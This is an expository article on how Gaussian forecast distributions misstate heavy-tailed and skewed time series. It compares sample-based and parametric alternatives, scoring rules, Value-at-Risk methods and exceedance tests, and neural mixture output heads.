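# When Gaussian forecast distributions misrepresent real series, and what sample-based alternatives gain

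## What a forecast distribution is, and how a Gaussian one goes wrong

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as hourly wind speed, monthly sales of a spare part or the daily return on a stock index. The simplest forecast of a future value is a single number, called a point forecast. A probabilistic forecast gives a forecast distribution, which consists of the probabilities of all the values that a future observation could take. The most familiar forecast distribution is the Gaussian, or normal, distribution, which is a symmetric bell curve. Two numbers determine it completely, the mean, which is its centre, and the standard deviation, which measures its spread. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

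Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, list weather prediction, the Bank of England's inflation report and portfolio risk management among the uses of forecast distributions. Decisions in these areas depend on more than the mean. A shop manager who stocks exactly the mean demand will run out in about half of all weeks. To run out in only one week in ten, the manager needs the 90% quantile, the value that demand stays at or below with a probability of 90%. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles, so the central 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. A full distribution gives every quantile and every interval. Getting a full distribution from only a mean and a spread requires an assumption about its shape, very often that it is a bell curve.

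### Where "plus or minus 1.96" comes from

The usual prediction interval has the form

point forecast ± z × standard deviation of the forecast error,

where z comes from a table of the Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, and within 1.28 standard deviations 80% of the time. The guide that the company Nixtla publishes for its forecasting software lists these same multipliers. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes the formula as the source of most intervals that forecasters calculate in practice.

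ARIMA models (autoregressive integrated moving-average models) predict a series from its own recent values and recent errors. In the simplest one, each value equals a constant α times the previous value, plus a random shock. One step ahead, the only unknown is the next shock, so the forecast error equals that shock. Two steps ahead, the error is the second shock plus α times the first, with variance (1 + α²)σ², where σ² is the variance of a single shock. At longer horizons the error is still a weighted sum of shocks. Statisticians usually assume that the shocks are independent and Gaussian with constant variance, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. The forecast distribution is therefore Gaussian because the shocks were assumed to be.

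Exponential smoothing, which is widely used in business forecasting, takes a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast. This rule contains no probabilities, but it is optimal for one particular ARIMA model, so forecasters borrow that model's formula for the error variance h steps ahead. The formula is [1 + (h − 1)α²]σ², where α is here the weight on the latest observation and σ² is the one-step error variance. If α is 0.3, the standard deviation ten steps ahead is √1.81, or about 1.35, times the one-step figure. The interval widens with the horizon, but the shape of the distribution doesn't change.

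A neural network trained on squared error leads to the same formula. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared gap between output and outcome, and the number with the smallest expected squared gap is the mean. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) points out that absolute error would yield the median. The network doesn't output a spread, so to get an interval, a user can compute the standard deviation of the errors on data held back from training and multiply it by 1.96. Only the multiplication by 1.96 assumes that the errors are Gaussian, since squared error leads to the mean whatever shape they have.

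Real forecast errors are often not Gaussian. Chatfield advises forecasters who use the formula to look for two departures: asymmetry and heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more likely than under a Gaussian with the same variance. Asymmetry is typical of annual economic quantities that grow steadily and cannot fall below zero. Heavy tails can occur without asymmetry. Vávra (2018), in *Assessing Distributional Properties of Forecast Errors*, tested macroeconomic forecast errors for the G7 countries and concluded that they could reasonably be assumed symmetric but not normal.

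### The alternatives

The smallest change is to swap the Gaussian for another parametric family, a fixed formula with a few numbers to estimate. The Student-t distribution has heavier tails, the gamma distribution is skewed, and the negative binomial suits counts. Taking logarithms first has a similar effect. The forecaster computes a 95% interval for the logarithm and takes antilogs of both ends, which gives an asymmetric interval that still has a 95% probability of containing the outcome. A family that fits the data makes efficient use of few observations. If it does not fit, Perez-Diaz and colleagues note, the estimates become biased and the intervals lose their calibration. This applies to a badly chosen Student-t as well as to a Gaussian.

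Forecasters can avoid choosing a distribution family by using a model's past errors. Chatfield recounts how Williams and Goodman did this in 1971 with a series of business telephone lines. They fitted a model to the first part of the series, forecast the next values, recorded the errors, then moved the dividing line forward one month and repeated the process. The errors looked more like a gamma distribution than a Gaussian, and Williams and Goodman built their intervals directly from the percentage points of the recorded errors. Bootstrapping extends the idea to longer horizons. The forecaster draws a past error at random, adds it to the one-step forecast, feeds the result back into the model as if it had been observed, and repeats these steps until the future path is complete. Further paths are generated the same way. Conformal prediction, which Nixtla now offers for every model in its library,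 also sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out data. With all these methods, faults in the errors carry over to the forecasts. Errors on the data used to fit the model are usually too small, and Chatfield cites growth-curve forecasts by Meade and Islam in which the bootstrap intervals were "far too narrow".

Quantile regression estimates quantiles directly rather than modelling the mean. The forecaster fits a separate model for each quantile, such as the 10% and the 50%, or a single network with one output per quantile. Each is trained with a loss function that has its minimum at the right quantile. The spacing between quantiles can be uneven, so skewness needs no special treatment. The method is weak in the tails, because a model trained on levels from 10% to 90% gives no estimate of the 99% quantile, and extrapolating to it again requires an assumption about the distribution's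 shape.

Simulation produces a set of possible futures. Weather centres perturb their best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, run a physical model forward from each perturbed start, and treat the results as a sample from the forecast distribution. Statistical models and neural networks can generate paths one step at a time. Whole paths show how the days depend on each other, which separate distributions for each day do not. Suppose the return on each of the next two days has a standard deviation of 1%. The standard deviation of the two-day total is 1.4% if the days are independent, 2% if they move together perfectly, and zero if they cancel exactly. The two daily distributions alone don't determine which case applies.

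A forecast is non-parametric if its shape comes from the data rather than from a family chosen in advance, and sample-based if it consists of a set of possible values. A forecast can have either property without the other. Ten thousand random draws from a Gaussian make a sample-based forecast that is still parametric and has the same tail errors as the Gaussian formula. In Chatfield's account of simulation, the analyst draws the shocks from such an assumed distribution. A grid of quantiles from quantile regression can be non-parametric without containing any draws. Resampled past errors have both properties. When a sample-based method beats a Gaussian, the gain could therefore come from the more flexible shape, the joint paths, or a better mean, and knowing only that the method is sample-based is not enough to identify which. Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) compared representatives of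 the main approaches on common tasks in *Beyond Point Forecasts* and found that none dominated.

### Checking a forecast distribution

We will observe only one value for next Tuesday, not the true distribution behind it, so checking forecast distributions requires many forecasts and outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the 90% intervals should contain the outcome. The share that do is called the interval's coverage. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose aiming for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

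The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels together. For each forecast, take the probability that the forecast distribution F gave to values at or below the outcome y:

p = F(y).

If the outcome lands on the forecast's 30% quantile, p is 0.3. For a calibrated forecast of a continuous quantity, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many PIT values is flat. (Counts, which jump from one whole number to the next, need a modified version.)

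If the distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped instead of flat. For example, if a Gaussian forecast has half the correct standard deviation, 41% of outcomes fall outside its 90% intervals. If the distributions are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle, and if their means are biased, it slopes.

A symmetric forecast for a skewed quantity produces a lopsided histogram. For example, suppose outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the standard model for waiting times, and the forecast is a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. The Gaussian puts 16% of its probability below zero, where no outcome can fall, so the left end of the histogram is empty. The bin from 0.2 to 0.3 holds 23% of the outcomes instead of 10%. The bars rise again at the right end, and 3.6% of outcomes exceed the forecast's 99%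 quantile.

### Pinball loss, CRPS and log score

A scoring rule ranks forecasters by assigning a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the distribution they believe. Plausible rules can fail this test. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) examines one that adds the squared error of the mean to the stated variance, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by claiming no uncertainty. That paper treats scores as rewards, but most later work treats them as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The formulas below follow the later convention, so lower scores are better.

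The pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ and an outcome y, it is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 9 when the outcome is ten units above the forecast q and 1 when it is ten units below. Raising q slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit when the outcome lies above q and increases it by 0.1 per unit when the outcome lies below. These changes balance on average when one outcome in ten lies above q, which makes q the 90% quantile.

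Averaging the pinball loss over all levels and doubling it gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from F. The right-hand version is convenient for samples. If the forecast consists of three equally likely values 0, 0 and 6 and the outcome is 3, the average distance to the outcome is 3, the average distance between two draws is 8/3, and the CRPS is 3 − 4/3 = 1.67, in the units of the data. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ there is a closed form,

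CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. For a point forecast the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, so it can compare forecasters who state a spread with forecasters who do not.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the density f that the forecast gave to the outcome:

LogS(f, y) = −log f(y).

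The log score depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. Far out in the tail of a Gaussian, it grows with the square of the distance from the mean, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to that distance. A few surprising outcomes can therefore dominate an average log score. Gneiting and colleagues call the CRPS more robust for this reason, but that robustness is a drawback for anyone who cares about rare events.

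### A Gaussian forecast for Student-t outcomes

The table shows how large these effects can be when outcomes follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and has heavy tails. Its variance is 5/3, so its standard deviation is 1.291. The forecast is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which is the best Gaussian forecast the standard formulas could give. The upper-tail thresholds are in standard deviations above the mean, and the lower tail mirrors them.

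| Stated chance of exceeding the threshold | Gaussian threshold | Actual chance of exceeding it | Correct threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.67 | 21.2% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 7.9% | 1.14 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.4% | 1.56 |
| 2.5% | 1.96 | 2.6% | 1.99 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.5% | 2.61 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.52% | 4.57 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.24% | 7.50 |

The Gaussian's central 80% interval covers 84.1% of outcomes and its 50% interval covers 57.6%, so it is too wide in the middle. It is too narrow in the tails, where a forecast once-in-a-thousand event happens about five times as often as forecast, and a once-in-ten-thousand event 24 times as often. Both errors arise because much of a Student-t's variance comes from a few extreme values, and a Gaussian with the same variance has to spread it over the bulk of the distribution. Rescaling does not help, because shrinking the Gaussian until its 80%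 interval covers exactly 80% of outcomes raises the share of outcomes above its 99.9% quantile from 0.52% to 0.81%.

The error changes from one kind to the other between the two regions, close to the 97% quantile. The 95% interval covers 94.7% of outcomes, so a forecaster who checks coverage only at 95% will find almost nothing wrong.

The PIT histogram can also mislead here. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With ten bins, the two middle bars in this example each hold about 12% of the outcomes and the outermost bars each hold 8%, which is the hump shape that a too-wide forecast produces. With twenty bins, the outermost bars are still too low, at 4.4% instead of 5%. The excess of extremes is clear only with bins of about 1%, where the end bars are 50% higher than they should be.

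The average CRPS also changes little. The correct Student-t has an expected CRPS of 0.692, and the Gaussian's is about 0.695, half a percent worse, even though its rare-event probabilities are wrong by factors of five and more. The expected log score goes from 1.628 to 1.674. The difference is easier to see in single outcomes. At five standard deviations from the mean, the log score is 13.7 for the Gaussian and 7.7 for the Student-t. Half a percent may be a fair measure of the Gaussian's error for someone interested in the middle of the distribution, but someone who must hold capital or build a flood wall against the 99.9% quantile needs to check the forecast at that quantile.

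### The distribution for one date and the histogram of a whole series

In the calculation above, every outcome came from the same distribution. But in most series, the distribution changes over time. This matters for diagnosis because a changing mean or variance can look like an error in shape.

Suppose that returns are exactly Gaussian every day, with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on turbulent days, and that one day in five is turbulent. A histogram of all the days pooled together has heavy tails. Its standard deviation is 1.61, and about 1% of days lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, ten times the Gaussian share. Yet a Gaussian forecast with the right standard deviation for each day would be perfect. Issuing the pooled histogram as a non-parametric forecast would put the chance of such a rise at 1% every day, when the true chance is nearly 5% on turbulent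 days and less than one in a million on calm ones. The forecaster needs the conditional distribution, which is the distribution given what is known on the forecast date, and the pooled histogram gives little information about it.

In *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) ran this kind of test on 8,000 returns simulated from a GARCH model with Student-t shocks, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and yesterday's squared surprise. A constant Gaussian forecast with the correct overall mean and variance produced a butterfly-shaped PIT histogram, with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end. The economists then estimated the pooled distribution from the first 4,000 returns and issued it unchanged for each of the remaining 4,000. This made the histogram almost perfectly flat. Good one-step forecasts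 also produce independent PIT values, but here the values' squared deviations from their average were strongly correlated from one day to the next, because volatile days cluster.

A changing mean has the same effect. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each day's mean is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the outcome scatters around it with variance 1. One forecaster knows the day's mean, while another ignores it and always forecasts the pooled distribution, a Gaussian with variance 2. Both have flat PIT histograms, and their 90% intervals cover 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, respectively. But the informed forecaster's intervals have an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the other, and its CRPS is 0.56, compared with 0.78. Ignoring the day's mean therefore raises the CRPS by nearly 40%, whereas the wrong shape raised it by half a percent in the Student-t example.

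Changing the shape of a forecast distribution does not correct a wrong mean. Chatfield describes a case from Draper, who assembled ten econometric models of the oil price using data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which is the only part the standard interval includes. Heavier tails would have widened each interval somewhat, but they would have accounted poorly for the possibility that the model itself was wrong.

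Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead wind-speed forecasts for the Stateline wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The non-parametric method added its own 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed. Its 50% and 90% intervals covered 50.9% and 89.2% of outcomes, close to the target. A Gaussian autoregression, with any probability of negative speeds moved to zero, covered 55.6% and 90.4%. Its 50% interval was too wide, much as in the Student-t case, though a variance that changes with the weather would have the same effect. The Gaussian nevertheless had the better CRPS, 1.12 metres per second against 1.20. A third model, which distinguished weather regimes, let the spread vary and used readings from two nearby towers, reached 0.97. Its 90% intervals were 5.31 metres per second wide on average, against 6.55 for the autoregression and 7.51 for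 the non-parametric method. Because that model changed the mean, the variance and the shape together, we can't tell how much of its lead over the Gaussian came from the shape alone.

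## Daily stock returns and bank loss limits: heavy tails

By August 2007, Goldman Sachs's flagship hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since January. To explain the loss, David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such moves would occur if daily losses followed a Gaussian distribution. A loss more than three standard deviations beyond the mean would occur about once in three years of trading, one beyond four once in 126 years, one beyond five once in about 14,000 years, and one beyond 25 once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. Press commentators had spoken of a once-in-100,000-years event, but under a Gaussian that describes a move of only about 5.4 standard deviations.

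A loss that is extremely unlikely under a Gaussian is evidence against the Gaussian. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this point about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the Gaussian against a rival distribution after the loss are the prior odds multiplied by the loss's probability under the Gaussian divided by its probability under the rival. A ten-standard-deviation loss has a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ under the Gaussian. Under a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one day in 40,000. Someone who began a million to one in favour of the Gaussian, with this Student-t as the only alternative, would end up more than a trillion to one against it.

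Under the same Student-t, a 25-standard-deviation day comes about once in 15,000 years, which moves the decimal point in the Gaussian estimate by about 131 places. Dowd and colleagues dismissed heavy tails in a footnote because moving it a hundred places would still leave such a day practically impossible. Several such days in a row would still be practically impossible under the Student-t if days were independent. A more plausible explanation for a run of them is an outdated standard deviation. If the true standard deviation had risen tenfold, each 25-standard-deviation move was really a 2.5-standard-deviation move. A risk forecast can therefore have the wrong shape or the wrong variance, and the methods below differ in which they address.

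### Four ways to forecast a one-day loss limit

Banks usually measure market risk by Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small, specified probability. The one-day 1% VaR is the 1% quantile of tomorrow's return with the sign reversed. Since the mid-1990s, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has allowed banks to calculate their capital requirements with their own VaR models.

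Suppose a stock index's daily returns have had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1% over the past 500 days, and today the index falls by 4%. A bank needs tomorrow's 1% VaR.

The simplest method assumes a Gaussian with constant variance. Its 1% quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the VaR before today's fall was 2.33%. Adding one 4% fall to 500 ordinary days raises the estimated standard deviation to about 1.015% and the VaR to 2.36%.

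Historical simulation uses past returns instead of a Gaussian distribution. The bank sorts the past 500 returns and takes the fifth-largest loss as its 1% VaR, so the forecast reflects any skewness or heavy tails in those returns. But today's fall only adds one entry near the top of the list, which moves the fourth-largest loss to fifth. With 500 roughly Gaussian returns, this raises the VaR by about 0.09 percentage points.

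A GARCH model (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) updates the variance every day:

σ²(tomorrow) = ω + α × (today's surprise)² + β × σ²(today).

The surprise is the difference between the return and its forecast mean. With ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, which are plausible values for returns in percent, the long-run variance is 1. Today's fall makes tomorrow's variance 0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.20, so the standard deviation rises from 1% to 1.48%. With Gaussian errors the VaR becomes 3.45%. Student-t errors add a parameter, the degrees of freedom, which the forecaster estimates together with ω, α and β. At 5 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.61 instead of 2.33, which gives a VaR of 3.87%. A skewed-t distribution has one more parameter, which allows the tail of losses to be heavier than the tail of gains.

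Filtered historical simulation combines the GARCH variance with the empirical shape. *Value-at-Risk forecasting ability of filtered historical simulation for non-Normal GARCH returns* (Adcock, Areal and Oliveira, 2011) sets out the steps, following work by Barone-Adesi and co-authors from 1999. The forecaster fits a GARCH model and divides each past surprise by the standard deviation the model gave for that day. The results are standardized residuals, which should be roughly independent and have the same distribution on calm and turbulent days. The forecaster then draws one at random, multiplies it by tomorrow's standard deviation, adds the forecast mean, and repeats this many times. The 1% quantile of the simulated returns gives the VaR.

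In the example, a past fall of 3% on a day with a forecast standard deviation of 1% is rescaled to a fall of 4.4% tomorrow. If the forecast was 3% that day, the same fall is rescaled to 1.5%. If the 1% quantile of the standardized residuals is −2.8, the VaR is 4.15%. A one-day VaR needs only this multiplication, without random draws. The draws become useful over several days, because each simulated return affects the next day's variance, so a large loss on the first day makes a large loss on the second more likely.

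### Why plain historical simulation reacts late

Historical simulation gives a return from two years ago the same weight as yesterday's, so it understates risk when a turbulent period follows a long calm. The table illustrates this with the calm and turbulent days used earlier, whose standard deviations are 1% and 3%. It gives the chance that the next day's loss exceeds the stated 1% VaR. The GARCH model has the parameters above and Gaussian errors, and both columns use each method's typical forecast.

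| Turbulent days so far | Historical simulation, 500-day window | Gaussian GARCH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.7% |

Neither method predicts the first bad day. A month later, the GARCH model has corrected most of its error, but the historical VaR has hardly moved because 20 turbulent returns among 500 are too few to dominate the largest losses. The GARCH figure stays above 1% because the model's forecasts always include some reversion to the long-run variance. If the market calms after 100 turbulent days, the historical VaR becomes too high. All the turbulent returns remain in the window for another 400 trading days, during which the bank holds capital against a VaR of about 4.9% when 2.3% would be enough.

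Over many years the two errors can offset each other, so the average share of exceedances looks right. This happened with the constant pooled forecast that Diebold and colleagues tested.

### Testing a VaR model by its exceedances

An exceedance is a day on which the loss is larger than the VaR. If a 1% VaR is correct, each day has a 1% chance of being an exceedance, independent of other days. One standard test checks the 1% rate, and another checks independence.

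Kupiec's test, from 1995, checks the rate. For x exceedances in n days and an intended rate p, it compares the likelihood of the record under p with its likelihood under the observed rate x/n:

LR = −2 ln { pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ / [(x/n)ˣ(1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ] }.

If the model is correct, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a test at the 5% level rejects the model when LR exceeds 3.84.

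A trading year has about 250 days, so a correct 1% VaR produces 2.5 exceedances a year on average. LR is 5.03 with no exceedances, 1.18 with one, 3.56 with six and 5.50 with seven, so the test accepts any count from one to six. A model whose true exceedance rate is 2% has one to six exceedances in 76% of years. A correct model fails the test in 9% of years, mostly because it has no exceedances.

Smaller errors are hard to detect. In the earlier example, 1.5% of Student-t outcomes fell beyond the Gaussian forecast's 99% quantile. A VaR model with that error passes a one-year test 89% of the time, compared with 91% for a perfect model. Even with 2,000 days of data, about eight years, Kupiec's test rejects the faulty model only about half the time.

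Christoffersen's 1998 test checks independence by comparing the share of exceedances on days that follow an exceedance with the share on all other days. If a 1% VaR has the expected 20 exceedances in 2,000 days, but five of them fall on the day after another, the rate is 25% after an exceedance and 0.76% otherwise. Kupiec's LR is then zero, while the independence statistic is about 25, far above the critical value of 3.84. Plain historical simulation is prone to such clustering. The test compares only neighbouring days, so it misses clusters in which two quiet days separate successive exceedances. Forecasters often add the two statistics to test rate and independence together.

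### What the comparisons found

The best-known comparison of these methods is *Value-at-Risk Prediction* by Kuester, Mittnik and Paolella (2006), which used more than 30 years of daily returns on the NASDAQ Composite, an American stock index. Most methods performed inadequately, although several would have satisfied the regulatory rules of the time. A GARCH model with heavy-tailed errors performed best, with tail quantiles taken from extreme value theory, which fits a separate distribution to the most extreme residuals. A variant of filtered historical simulation and a mixture of distributions with time-varying variances did nearly as well. All three methods let the variance change, and none assumes a single Gaussian shape. The CAViaR models, which predict today's VaR directly from yesterday's VaR and return without specifying the rest of the distribution, did badly, apart from one extended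 version.

Two of the same economists also defended the Gaussian GARCH model. In *Accurate Value-at-Risk Forecasting Based on the (good old) Normal-GARCH Model*, Hartz, Mittnik and Paolella (2006) kept the simple model and corrected its VaR forecasts. They drew from the standardized residuals to simulate 500 return histories and refitted the Gaussian GARCH to each. They then sorted the 500 resulting VaR forecasts for the same day, together with the original, from most to least cautious. For the next day, they used the forecast at the least cautious rank that would have kept exceedances at or below the target over the previous 250 days. A 500-day look-back gave similar results.

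The tests of the method covered three stock indices and two exchange rates, with 2,000 one-day forecasts for each series up to the end of 2004. The table shows the exceedance rates for the German DAX index and the dollar-pound exchange rate.

| Intended rate | DAX: Gaussian GARCH | DAX: Student-t GARCH | DAX: corrected Gaussian | Pound: Gaussian GARCH | Pound: Student-t GARCH | Pound: corrected Gaussian |
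| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.60% | 1.25% | 1.00% | 1.35% | 0.75% | 1.10% |
| 2% | 2.80% | 2.70% | 2.50% | 2.80% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| 5% | 6.75% | 6.80% | 5.35% | 4.85% | 5.65% | 5.45% |
| 10% | 12.30% | 12.90% | 10.40% | 9.20% | 10.75% | 10.50% |

On the pound, the Gaussian GARCH had too many exceedances at 1% and too few at 10%, as expected with heavy tails. On the DAX it had too many at every level, which heavy tails alone cannot produce. Volatility forecasts that were too low or returns skewed towards losses would explain this pattern. A symmetric Student-t corrects neither problem. It lowered the DAX exceedance rate at 1%, where its quantile is further out than the Gaussian's, but raised it at 10%, where its quantile is closer in. The resampling correction worked better because it responds to the number of past exceedances, whatever caused them. Kupiec's test at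 the 5% level rejected the Gaussian GARCH for the DAX at all ten intended rates from 1% to 10% and the Student-t version at nine. With the 250-day look-back, the test did not reject the corrected forecasts at any of the ten rates on any of the five series.

The correction has limits. At the 1% level, a 250-day look-back permits only two exceedances, so the chosen rank depends on a handful of days, and during the test the rank swung across almost the whole range. For the pound, the uncorrected Gaussian GARCH had the better exceedance rate at half of the levels. Hartz and colleagues also simulated ten series from a more complicated volatility model with Student-t errors and tested each at ten levels. Kupiec's test of the exceedance rate rejected the plain Gaussian GARCH in 56 of the 100 cases and the corrected one in 3. However, the correction does little about clustering of exceedances. Christoffersen's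 independence test rejected the plain model in 19 cases and the corrected one in 25.

Both this correction and filtered historical simulation use a Gaussian GARCH to measure volatility but discard its Gaussian quantiles. Paolella and Taschini objected in 2008 that this can fail if the residuals are far from the distribution the filter assumes. Their example was the market for carbon emission allowances, where 29% of daily returns were exactly zero. Adcock and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the filter needs only consistent estimates of the GARCH parameters, which fitting with a Gaussian likelihood can provide even if the errors are not Gaussian. In their simulations of three kinds of non-Gaussian returns, including a series with 29% zeros, filtered historical simulation based on a Gaussian GARCH gave accurate VaR forecasts. On six stock indices, the choice between Gaussian, Student-t and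 skewed-t filters made little difference to coverage.

The form of the variance equation mattered more. Exceedances on the six indices were not independent enough, and an asymmetric GARCH, in which falls and rises of the same size affect volatility differently, made them substantially more independent. The heavy-tailed filter in the winning NASDAQ method may therefore have contributed less than the flexible tail that Kuester and colleagues added to it, but the two effects can't be separated because the ranking compares only complete methods.

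### Neural networks with Gaussian and mixture outputs

The same choice arises in neural forecasting models at the output head, the last part of the network, which turns the network's internal state into a forecast distribution. In *Heads, Not Backbones*, He and Zhang (2026) paired each of four networks with three different heads. The point head gives a single number, to which they added Gaussian noise with the spread of the training errors. The Gaussian head gives a mean and a standard deviation that can both vary between forecasts. The mixture head gives a weighted combination of four Gaussians, which can be skewed or have heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

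The main data were monthly returns on the S&P 500 index of American shares from 1871 to 2023. He and Zhang repeated the comparison on four daily series, including the VIX, an index of the S&P 500 volatility implied by option prices. The table gives the average improvement in CRPS over a reference network with a point head, so negative numbers mean a worse forecast.

| Series | Point head | Gaussian head | Mixture head |
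| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500, monthly returns | −0.09% | +1.18% | +3.59% |
| S&P 500, daily returns | +0.02% | +0.48% | +0.97% |
| VIX, daily level | −0.08% | −24.40% | +3.84% |
| 10-year US Treasury yield, daily | −2.05% | −4.72% | −0.62% |
| Euro–dollar returns, daily | 0.00% | −6.96% | −0.06% |

The mixture beats the single Gaussian by half a percent on daily stock returns. The correct shape gained about as much in the earlier Student-t calculation, so the gain in the tail could still be large.

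Much of the 24% loss on the VIX must come from a badly placed mean. In He and Zhang's results, the Gaussian head's squared error, which depends only on the centre of the forecast, was nearly four times that of forecasting no change, whereas the other two heads came within 5% of that benchmark. A different shape around the same mean would not have corrected that error. He and Zhang instead attribute the failure to shape, since a single Gaussian cannot represent an index that usually stays low and sometimes spikes.

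How well the mixture forecasts the tail of the monthly returns depends on the VaR level. At the 5% VaR, one month ahead, its pinball loss was 8.9% lower than the point head's and 4.5% lower than the Gaussian head's. At the 1% VaR, it was 7.2% higher than the point head's. He and Zhang attribute the higher loss to the thin tails of the mixture's four Gaussians and suggest fitting a separate tail distribution. But the point head's forecast is also Gaussian, so thin tails cannot be the whole explanation. The exceedance counts are also inconclusive. In 640 test months, the mixture's 1% VaR had about 5 exceedances with the TimesNet network and about 10 with N-BEATS. The expected number is 6.4, and chance could easily produce either count.

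The 640 months come from five test periods, or folds, of 128 months each, and most of the paper's significance tests treat each fold as one observation. The best network's average gain of 6.42%, one month ahead, lies outside its 95% bootstrap interval, which runs from −2.31% to 3.89%. He and Zhang attribute the mismatch to large differences between folds and call their significance tests suggestive. They also report that N-BEATS with a mixture head passed Kupiec's test at the 1% level in every fold. A model passes that test with zero to four exceedances in 128 months, and one with twice the intended exceedance rate would pass in all five folds more than half the time. The mixture head did not help reliably in crises. With TimesNet, it beat the Gaussian head by 13.9% for forecasts twelve months ahead during the 1970s stagflation, but was 5.3% worse one month ahead in the 2008 financial crisis.

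The same paper has evidence that changing variance matters more than changing shape. A GARCH model with a mixture fitted to its residuals improved the one-month CRPS by 12.9%, twice the gain of the best network. With Gaussian residuals the improvement was 14.6%, though its exact size is uncertain because another Gaussian GARCH in the paper scored slightly worse than the reference. On daily S&P 500 returns, the GARCH model with mixture residuals performed best at all four horizons, from one to 20 days, with gains of about 4%. It lost this advantage at long monthly horizons, and six months ahead its CRPS was 50% worse than the reference.

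### Price bubbles and forecasts with two peaks

In all the methods so far, the typical forecast has a single peak. During a price bubble, the price may be likely either to keep rising or to collapse, with little probability in between. A bell curve centred between these two outcomes, even one with heavier tails, peaks where the price is unlikely to land.

Econometricians model such episodes with noncausal autoregressions, which express each value in terms of later ones. In the simplest one, each value equals 0.9 times the next value plus a random shock. The series climbs by about 11% per step before a very large shock and drops back immediately afterwards. The equation describes the pattern of a bubble and does not mean that the future causes the present.

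The two peaks arise because the shocks have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a shock larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−1.4), so that the variance is infinite. If today's value is extremely high, a single huge shock is almost certainly responsible, but its date is unknown. A shock k steps ahead must be 1/0.9ᵏ times as large as today's value, which makes it less likely by a factor of 0.9^(1.4k). Summing over the possible dates gives a 64% chance that the bubble survives three more steps and the value reaches about 1.37 times today's. Otherwise the value will have fallen back towards zero. The probability-weighted average is about 0.88 times today's value, which is not close to either outcome.

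Peignon, Rossi and Thomas (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting in the Presence of Explosive Bubbles*, trained a network on simulated series of this kind. The network outputs a mixture of two skewed Student-t distributions, because Gaussian components would underestimate the extremes however the network combined them. Since extreme values are rare, the researchers gave them more weight in training, then used separate data to correct the probabilities the weighting had distorted.

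When the forecast had two peaks, the errors of conventional point forecasts were roughly three to seven times as large as at other times. The mixture's 95% intervals, one around each peak, together covered between 84% and 94% of outcomes, so they were somewhat too narrow in every setting. The crash probabilities were less accurate. When the predicted probability of a crash was 30% to 40%, crashes occurred in 20% to 61% of cases, depending on the shocks and the horizon. These results used 10,000 observations for training and another 10,000 for the correction, far more than most price series contain.

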